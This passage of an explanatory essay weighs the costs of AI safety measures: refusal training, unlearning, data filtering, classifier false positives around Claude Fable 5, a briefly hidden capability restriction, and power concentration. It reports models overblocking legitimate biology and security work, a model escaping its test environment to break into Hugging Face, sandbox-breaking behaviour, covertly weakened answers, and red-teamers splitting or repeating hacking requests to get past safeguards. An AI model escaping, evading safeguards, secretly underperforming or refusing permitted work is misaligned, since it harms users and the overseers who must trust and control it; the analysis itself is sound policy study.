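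*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies. It uses reinforcement learning, in which another AI model scores the answers, and mixes mathematics and coding problems into the safety training. It also uses a more permissive form of projection, which removes the safety gradient's overlap with the reasoning gradient only when the two conflict. A safety step that would improve reasoning goes ahead unchanged.

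The paper describes the result as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". On a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on LiveCodeBench, one of the two coding tests, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a loss that would still affect programmers but that slight gains elsewhere offset in the average. The projection contributed rather little. Without it, the mathematics score was 2.5 points lower and the LiveCodeBench score 1.2 points lower, so the other parts of the method probably account for most of the result.

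### Unlearning and neighbouring knowledge

To make a model unlearn a subject, developers typically use one collection of text for it to forget and another for it to retain. A technique called RMU trains the model so that its internal activations are scrambled on the first collection but stay largely unchanged on the second.

Models don't store subjects separately, so removing one can damage others. Knowing how a virus enters a cell is useful for making a weapon, a vaccine or a gene therapy. Training to remove a subject protects only the knowledge covered by the retained text, and related subjects missing from that text are at risk. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used RMU to remove medicine from a model and took the retained text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. Novels do little to protect a model's knowledge of biochemistry.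 This mattered little in their test of how easily an attacker could restore the medical knowledge, but it would matter a lot in a product for scientists.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a related technique that diverts the model's activations when it meets a forbidden subject, in *Deep Ignorance*. The model's scores on general tests fell only slightly. They then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the model each abstract along with its question. The treated model often failed to find answers in the text that an untreated model could find.

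This protects against an attacker with a search engine, but it makes the model less able to help a virologist read a new paper. The protection is also fragile. When the researchers trained the treated model further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents, the forbidden knowledge soon came back.

Other unlearning methods do more damage. Earlier studies found that one called TAR made models less fluent and weakened unrelated abilities, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues decided not to test it.

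### Gaps left by filtered training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. They used a published test on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge.

Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The strict version deleted every flagged document. A looser version used a small language model to review some of them and restored those the model classified as harmless.

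The version of the filtering that used the most computation took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and the training took 3.14 × 10²², so filtering added 0.83 per cent. About 70 per cent of the filtering computation went on building the filter, which a developer could reuse. Filtering should also add a smaller percentage as models grow. Training a model ten times as large on the same text takes about ten times as much computation, but filtering the text takes no more, so it would add less than 0.1 per cent.

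The effect of filtering on general ability was too small to measure with confidence. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1 per cent on four general tests, the strictly filtered one 55.5 and a more loosely filtered one 57.9. Most of the loosely filtered model's gain came from a reading test, on which the score rose from 47.1 to 54.1. Removing documents about viruses shouldn't make a model better at reading. If chance or an incidental difference in the data can add seven points to one test, a fall of 0.6 points in the average is little evidence of lost ability.

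The loss of legitimate specialist knowledge is harder to dismiss. In a test sample with many difficult cases, only 44 per cent of the documents the word list caught were about the target subjects. The list included "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the strict filter would have deleted a lot of ordinary medical text.

O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions to check whether their filter had also weakened the model's other knowledge. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. That makes sense for judging the filter's precision, but it means the check doesn't measure what virologists lose. One question in the stand-in test for bioweapons knowledge is about which viral vectors are best at delivering genes into cells.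 A gene therapist needs to know this, yet a lower score on the question counts as a success for the filter.

Rathi and Radford built a finer filter that works on single tokens, so it can remove one medical sentence from an article about Syria and leave the rest. In one version, the model reads the flagged words as context but doesn't learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaces them. As a stand-in for a dangerous subject, the researchers chose to remove all of medicine while keeping the closely related subject of biology.

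The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. It was slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects. Its training used more than 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. When whole documents were filtered, the factor was only about 30. These factors grew with model size, so a filter that leaves a modest gap in a small model may leave a much wider one in a large model.

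After further training to refuse medical questions, the model trained on text with blanked-out words refused them about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing more of the other questions. But it was poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to block questions about infectious disease and allow those about neurology would struggle, because the model learned too little about either.

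Specialists can get some of the lost knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models, unlike those treated with circuit breaking, could use information supplied with the question. They suggest that a company could connect its model to a restricted library for trusted users. Another approach confines the risky knowledge to a small group of weights during training, so the developer can delete those weights afterwards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run then yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

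Neither approach helps with losses that nobody has noticed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering one field can have substantial unintended effects on another. Filters can also remove more text about some cultures than others, which raises concerns about fairness as well as ability.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

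Developers can also add text to the training data that depicts AI systems behaving well. This method, called alignment pretraining, is based on the theory that a model learns from its training data how AI systems are expected to behave, and then behaves that way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They generated millions of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and makes the right choice. These made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The share of bad choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent on one set of scenarios, and from 40 to 6 per cent on a second set for which they had written no matching documents. Filtering out discussion of AI instead lowered the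 share on the first set only to 31 per cent.

One study describes the cost of adding extra documents to training as a "minimal safety tax", because the average score over seven ability tests fell by only two to four points. That average is misleading, because some scores fell much further. When the extra documents appeared throughout training, the score on easy science questions dropped from 85 to 74 per cent and the score on everyday physical reasoning from 66 to 55. When they appeared only near the end, the science score recovered to 83, but the general knowledge score fell from 53 to 47.

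Some of this may be noise, since the researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind. They also suggest that the original data had been tuned for several of these tests, so almost any addition would lower the scores. Adding the documents late preserved much of the benefit with a tenth as much text or less, so a developer could try several mixtures without training a new model each time.

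### From small open models to frontier systems

Nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the systems most people use. The largest model was the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, on which Sun, Liu and colleagues also tried their method. Its general-knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That small drop is encouraging, but they report no other test of general ability at that size. They give no scores for mathematics or coding, the skills that safety training damaged most in small reasoning models.

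There is some evidence that larger models lose less ability. Xie, Huang and colleagues repeated their refusal training on a model with 32 billion parameters. On the three tests used for both sizes, it lost an average of 26 points, against 47 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the improvement was all in mathematics. On graduate-level science, the larger model lost 25 points and the smaller one 14, partly because the larger one started with a higher score.

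The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as model size. After training on the STAR-1 safety data, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 17 points in experiments by Xie, Huang and colleagues, while another model of the same size lost only four in experiments by Sun, Liu and colleagues. The starting models, settings and tests all differed. The largest loss came from five passes through a narrow set of refusals with no ordinary tasks mixed in. OpenAI knew in 2022 that mixing in other text prevents much of the forgetting, and a company selling a frontier model would notice a 70-point fall in its mathematics score. The extreme figures are therefore probably not typical of frontier models, though a loss of a point or two, or a larger one in a skill that nobody tests, is quite plausible.

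Filtering leaves a deliberate gap in a model's knowledge, and in Rathi and Radford's experiments that gap widens with scale. Better engineering can spare more of the neighbouring subjects, but it can't give a vaccine designer the virology that the developer set out to remove. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result. To measure the loss directly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the filter. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to do this, with a computing contract of $476,000 for all their pretraining runs, but a second frontier model would cost vastly more. A cheaper check would be to train two smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and have working virologists try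 both.

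## Legitimate requests that get blocked

Safety classifiers can stop people from using abilities that a model still has. For example, a biologist whose question triggers a classifier gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The size of the loss depends on how often this happens, who it happens to and what they get instead.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier typically scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which the system intervenes. Suppose a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus scores 0.6, and an attacker's version of the same question scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.65 blocks the attacker's question and allows the researcher's. If the attacker rewords the question so that it scores 0.55, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.55 or lower to catch it, which also blocks the researcher's question.

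A stricter threshold makes a classifier miss less misuse but block more harmless requests, and a looser one does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both errors because it gives harmful and harmless requests more distinct scores.

Anthropic deliberately sets the thresholds of its safety classifiers low enough to block some requests it considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through, and it also weakens jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past the safeguards. A jailbreak that misleads the classifier only slightly will unlock a request in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

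Anthropic also blocks some work it knows is often legitimate, such as penetration testing, in which a security professional breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as false positives, because the classifier is meant to block such requests, even though authorised testers lose the model's help.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier correctly flags 95 of them. If it also flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless requests, it produces about 5,000 false positives, so only 1.9 per cent of all flags are correct. At a false positive rate of 0.38 per cent, it produces about 38,000 false positives, and only about 0.25 per cent of all flags are correct.

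This would still be a good classifier, since at the lower rate it would catch nearly every malicious request and flag only one harmless request in 2,000. Most of its flags would be wrong because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 per cent for half the flags to be correct.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block information about weapons, also block some harmless requests. Anthropic reports that the first generation added 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless requests that Claude refused. The redesigned version refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Assuming that 1,000 of 10 million requests were malicious and that the redesigned version flagged 95 per cent of them, about 16 per cent of its flags would be correct.

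A single flag is therefore weak evidence about the person who sent the request. A developer that closed accounts after one flag would mostly close innocent people's accounts.

Averages also hide who gets blocked. If 1 per cent of the 10 million requests were about biology, and all 5,000 false positives were among them, 5 per cent of biology requests would be wrongly blocked and no others would be. At the higher rate, 38 per cent of biology requests would be wrongly blocked.

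Long tasks are more likely than short ones to be interrupted by a false flag. An AI agent writing software may go through hundreds of exchanges in one session, and a flag on any of them can interrupt it. With a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent per exchange, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 exchanges is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At 0.38 per cent it is about 32 per cent. These calculations assume that flags occur independently, but in practice they probably cluster in sessions about sensitive subjects, so fewer sessions are interrupted but some are interrupted repeatedly.

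### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or frontier AI work, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. The biology classifier sent almost every biology question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. A biologist, however, might have had hardly any unaffected sessions.

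Anthropic expected biologists to be frustrated. It says it accepted the false positives because it didn't want to delay the model for everyone else and because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It adds that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, which makes a narrow block harder to build.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report published with the model, describes an exercise that suggests how much the model's biology block could matter, both for legitimate research and for preventing misuse. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. They used Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the block. Two of the three teams with a general biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Expert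 graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

Anthropic took the result as its strongest single sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise, which would help someone developing a new biological weapon. But the exercise was about protecting a crop, and plant biologists using Fable 5 could not get the same kind of help. Only six teams took part. None worked without the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate rather than a measurement.

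Users soon complained about the overblocking. It became a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), and one observer said that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

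The cybersecurity safeguards then became stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, which led to a government order that took the model offline for more than two weeks in June. Before bringing it back, Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier probably kept little from attackers.

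### Fewer blocks, from August to November

The 7 August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. It mainly helped people asking about lab results or symptoms, students learning biology, and healthcare professionals.

Total fallbacks must have fallen by less, because the other classifiers were still running. The fall would also have differed between products. If biology caused half the fallbacks in a chat app, an 85 per cent cut would reduce the total by about 43 per cent. In a coding tool where biology caused a tenth of them, the total would fall by only 8.5 per cent. (Both shares are hypothetical.)

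The revision did little for research. Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic said that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fallbacks fell by 85 per cent, but that figure gives a question about a sore throat the same weight as one about a new antiviral drug, so the value of the lost answers may have fallen by much less.

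Anthropic says Fable 5.1, released in September, mistakenly blocks 60 per cent fewer legitimate cybersecurity requests. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes a more precise version of this claim, that users of the coding tool Claude Code can expect around 60 per cent fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards.

Part of this improvement came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It still isn't allowed to look for them in compiled programs or to write exploits (programs that take advantage of vulnerabilities). The rule change helps defenders as much as a more accurate classifier would, but it also somewhat helps attackers who have the source code.

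Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If both claims are right, the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still directs organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos instead.

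The three percentages can't be multiplied to get a total improvement because the first measures biology fallbacks, the second interruptions to coding sessions and the third blocked requests.

### The same model under different safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a difference between their scores on the same test comes from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent, which is 5.1 points lower.

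This measures the loss more directly than before-and-after comparisons of safety training do, because nobody retrained the model in between. The estimate is still imprecise. Mythos 5.1 made 660 attempts and Fable 5.1 made 990, with standard errors between 1.6 and 2 points. If the attempts are treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference is about five points, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

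The tasks may also trigger the classifiers more often than most people's requests do, because many involve computational biology, physics simulation or other technical work. The loss could range from nothing for a lawyer to far more than five points for a virologist.

The comparison leaves out any ability lost during safety training, because both versions went through the same training. It also can't show how much misuse the safeguards prevented.

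Whether Fable 5.1's users are worse off depends on which model you compare it with. They get less than Mythos 5.1 would give them, but Claude Opus 5, which has looser safeguards, scored 52.3 per cent, and the earlier Fable 5 scored 42.0 per cent.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the test, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3. In 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard triggered and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 on its own, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so handing over a random 20.9 per cent of attempts should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points (0.209 × 5.3).

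The actual loss was 3.7 points. Chance could explain the difference. It's also possible that the classifiers flagged the tasks where Mythos 5 had its biggest advantage, or that the second model had trouble continuing work it hadn't started.

### Refusal, fallback and partial answers

How much users lose from a false positive depends on what they get instead. Anthropic's apps send the blocked Fable 5 request to an Opus model and notify the user. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they turn on this fallback.

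The independent tester Vals AI ran Fable 5 on the science test GPQA Diamond. With the fallback on, the model got 93.18 per cent of the questions right and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56 per cent and the model ranked 94th, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

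The fallback recovered so much because Opus 4.8 could already answer the questions. It recovers less on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6 per cent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

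When a classifier wrongly sends a request to a fallback model, the user loses the difference in capability between that model and the developer's best one. If the developer improves its best model but keeps the same fallback, the loss from each false positive grows, even if false positives become rarer. A better fallback reduces the loss, but it also gives more help to anyone whose dangerous request the classifier correctly caught.

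A model can also answer the harmless part of a request and decline the rest. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to give the dose of a drug to inject but explained how to make the injection safer. That advice could protect someone who is going to inject anyway, but it also helps them take the drug. Anthropic marked many replies of this kind as failures because they contained procedural detail, even though many of them discouraged drug use. Training a model to do well on such a test will push it towards refusing altogether.

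Partial answers can also add up to something harmful. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, split hacking tasks into smaller requests that looked defensive or educational. In four sessions its testers got a working exploit, but each time they needed a second, weaker model to supply critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results alone, in which case Fable 5.1's partial answers added little danger.

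Another option is to control what form the help takes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that most of the risk comes from letting people steer a model directly. A product that returns only a security alert or a patch (a correction to faulty software) is much less useful to an attacker, but the owner of a faulty program can still get it repaired. This works well for standard jobs such as scanning code, but not for open-ended research, where the scientist needs to ask follow-up questions.

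### A restriction that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that acted without notifying users. When the safeguard detected work on developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, the model still answered but gave less effective help. The original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists possible methods for doing this, including altering the prompt, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations) and using a lightly retrained version of the model.

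Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The restriction was meant to avoid speeding up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Concealing such a restriction can make it harder to evade, because users who know they have been blocked can keep rewording the request until it works.

But concealment causes problems that a visible block doesn't. A researcher who gets a refusal can switch to another model straight away, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days on bad code, or abandon a good idea because the model's version of it failed. False positives are also harder to correct, since users can't report a block they don't know about. Doubt also extends well beyond 0.03 per cent of traffic, because anyone doing related work has to wonder whether a poor answer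 was deliberate.

The criticism began within hours. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Some of the critics had usually agreed with Anthropic on safety. By the next day the company had reversed its decision to hide the restriction, and it now openly sends flagged requests to an Opus model. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. Visible false positives are easier to live with than hidden ones, because the people affected can complain or go elsewhere.

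### Defenders in cybersecurity

Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers. Someone investigating a hack needs to know how the malware works, and someone fixing a flaw in a program needs to know how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic divides such requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
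| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

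In practice, the classifiers also blocked work in the last category. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically handed over routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. These were false positives by Anthropic's definitions.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this loss the "safety penalty". Its main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed its response, though Talos does not say by how long. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch quickly, but a hospital or a town council might not.

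A refusal does much more harm in an emergency than on an ordinary day, because the attacker may be copying data while the defender looks for another tool. Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to prepare a substitute, such as a system that automatically sends refused requests to a model they control. That would remove most of the delay, though each team would have to pay to run and maintain a second model.

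Talos also argues that attackers escape the penalty because they can use open-weight models that refuse much less and have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The claim about reasoning partly weakens its complaint. If open-weight models are nearly as good, a defender who has one ready loses little when the leading model refuses. If they are much worse, defenders lose more, but attackers who rely on them are also at a disadvantage. Defenders are worst off in an emergency with no substitute ready, whatever the gap between the models.

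### Tests of unnecessary refusal

Developers test for unnecessary refusals by giving a model requests that sound sensitive but are fine to answer. Anthropic ran such a test in 2026 with prompts in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It also measured how often the models responded harmlessly to requests they should have declined.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai |
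|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes some on safety. For Fable 5.1, these instructions cut the share of unsafe responses from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent and raised unnecessary refusals from zero to 0.34 per cent. The rise in refusals was much smaller than the fall in unsafe responses, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in actual use, so 0.34 per cent could still mean many refusals if the test prompts were typical of what people ask. They probably aren't, because Anthropic deliberately chose sensitive subjects.

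Anthropic ran this test without the classifiers it uses on the finished product, so the test measures only refusals by the model itself. Fable 5 refused 0.01 per cent of harmless requests in Anthropic's test without a system prompt. Vals AI found that, with the classifiers on, the model refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The questions were different, but the gap is so wide that the classifiers must account for most of it. Someone choosing a model for a biology lab would learn almost nothing from the first figure.

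Anthropic's test of defensive coding comes closer to what users experience. The company took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used an AI model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The result depends on the AI model's judgment of what counts as defensive, so a sample checked by working security staff would be more convincing.

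## Power over capable models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5's safeguards block requests to write exploits, while Mythos 5 will write them for approved users. Fewer people therefore have access to this ability, and somebody has to choose who they are. Critics call this a concentration of power, a phrase that covers three different problems.

Power over capable models can take the form of market share, political control or users' dependence on a provider. If a few companies sell most of the capable AI, they can charge more for it and customers have less choice. A government or company has political control when it can decide what other people may do with AI. Users are dependent when they rely on a provider that can withdraw its service.

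Dependence on a supplier, control over how people use AI, and market concentration can each occur without the others. A hospital may depend on one of twenty suppliers if switching would take months. A government can give every company the same order and so control how everyone uses AI without reducing competition. A company could have most of the market but little power over its customers if they have all downloaded its model.

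### How safety measures create power

Withholding a model's weights mainly creates dependence on the developer. People who use a model through the developer's service lose it when the developer switches it off, retires it or closes their account, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this stability among the benefits of open weights.

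Trusted access gives developers some political control, because they have to decide whose work deserves the stronger model. It also affects competition among customers. If one of two security firms gets Mythos and the other doesn't, the first may win clients from the second even if its staff are no better.

Bans on distillation protect market share. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce the answers. The weaker model gains some of the strong model's abilities, and its developer avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce them. Fable 5's filters against copying are one way to enforce such a ban.

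Filters that block distillation have a safety rationale, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But they slow down careful competitors as well as careless ones. Suppose a rival could catch up in four months using distillation and seven without it. Blocking distillation delays an unguarded copy by three months and also gives the leading company three more months without an equal competitor. The filters may also flag a researcher who sends thousands of systematic questions to study a model's biases.

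State orders create political control directly. They also add to dependence, because customers then need the government's continued permission as well as the provider's.

Pravin Kaushal, an Indian entrepreneur, argues in The Wire that these measures together favour the companies that propose them. Vetted partners get the unrestricted model, and companies forbid customers to train competing models on its answers. Rules written in Washington and Sacramento shape what a hospital in Kochi or a bank in Mumbai may buy. Kaushal doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, but thinks people should judge a rule by who ends up bearing the burden.

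Kaushal also disagrees with critics who focus on the fixed cost of compliance, because California's AI safety law spared companies with revenue below $500 million and a startup in Bengaluru has more trouble with access and price. Kaushal's proposed remedies include requiring companies to publish false positive rates as a condition of selling to the Indian government, and setting aside a share of public computing power for defensive security research.

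### Howard's argument against centralising AI

In 2023 a group of researchers, many with connections to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that developers might need a licence. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) replied that such rules could destroy the society they were meant to protect.

Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, Howard starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe against misuse. The only sure way to stop people misusing the model is to withhold it and offer a narrow service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. But the people who run the service still have the full model. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next model faster, so their lead grows.

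If AI became extremely powerful, everyone who wanted money or influence would need the full model. Some would steal it or bribe an employee. Others would train their own, for roughly $100 million at 2023 prices, or seek jobs at the companies that had one. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world. Governments would also have to monitor personal computers, because people can train a model together over the internet. Howard expects a society of "haves" and "have-nots", in which the haves include organised crime and most law-abiding people have only the restricted service.

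Howard argues that licensing would do limited damage if AI's abilities level off, perhaps by letting some companies influence their regulator, but would leave AI in very few hands if it becomes the most powerful technology in history. The objection is therefore most serious if AI becomes that powerful, which is the situation licences are designed for.

Howard would rather release models openly and regulate what people do with them. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and governments would secure dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. He argues that most people don't want to hurt others, so defenders would far outnumber attackers if everyone had equal access.

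Howard says that restrictions can't stop models from spreading, because weights are easy to copy, but also that restrictions will leave a small group with overwhelming power. The group won't be small if copies spread to everyone. But if most people can't get a copy, the restrictions are keeping the model from most would-be attackers. Both claims can be true only if copies reach rich companies, governments and criminals but go no further. That is possible, since a stolen model is worth more to a thief who doesn't share it.

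Howard also thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that transformative general AI had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. That view looks much less secure now. In April 2026, two new models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### The case for keeping some models closed

AISI argues for caution about open weights but acknowledges that they have real benefits, including privacy, low cost and some kinds of safety research. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them, add classifiers or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights can often remove refusal training too, though AISI's testers didn't need to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again a few times until it complied.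 The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Howard replies that centralisation may also be impossible to undo, because the people who gain power from it will defend it. That's a fair point, but it's less certain, since governments have sometimes repealed bad rules, whereas nobody can delete every copy of a downloaded file.

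Wide access could also help someone seize power. Anyone trying to take over a country has needed many people to cooperate, and some of them might refuse. An AI that obeyed every instruction could replace some of those people. In one of AISI's tests, a model has to break into a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A long attempt cost about $46, so money would hardly be an obstacle. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and overthrowing a government is much harder than breaking into a company.

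The same danger exists when only a few people have the model. A president or chief executive with a much better model than anyone else could use it to seize power, and the victims would be less able to resist. Restricting access therefore helps only if the people with access can check one another. There is some evidence that they can. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Defense Department responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk". If the models had been open-weight, the Pentagon could have run them without Anthropic's agreement.

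Having more defenders than attackers does not guarantee protection either, because some defences are slow. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an experiment on the web browser Firefox. Firefox's makers publish security fixes in its code before users get the update, and a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Extra defenders would help only if they got updates to users faster.

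Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is one of the main advocates of open models. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes in the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) how a New Zealand broadcaster is building speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. He also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Krikorian stresses that none of them asked permission or could have rented what they needed.

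These examples make a strong case against dependence, but none involves a dangerous ability, and AISI is worried mainly about models that have one. Governments could leave the cassava model alone and still restrict a model that hacks well. The hard cases are large general models that have both useful and dangerous abilities, because releasing the weights makes both available.

### The order of June 2026

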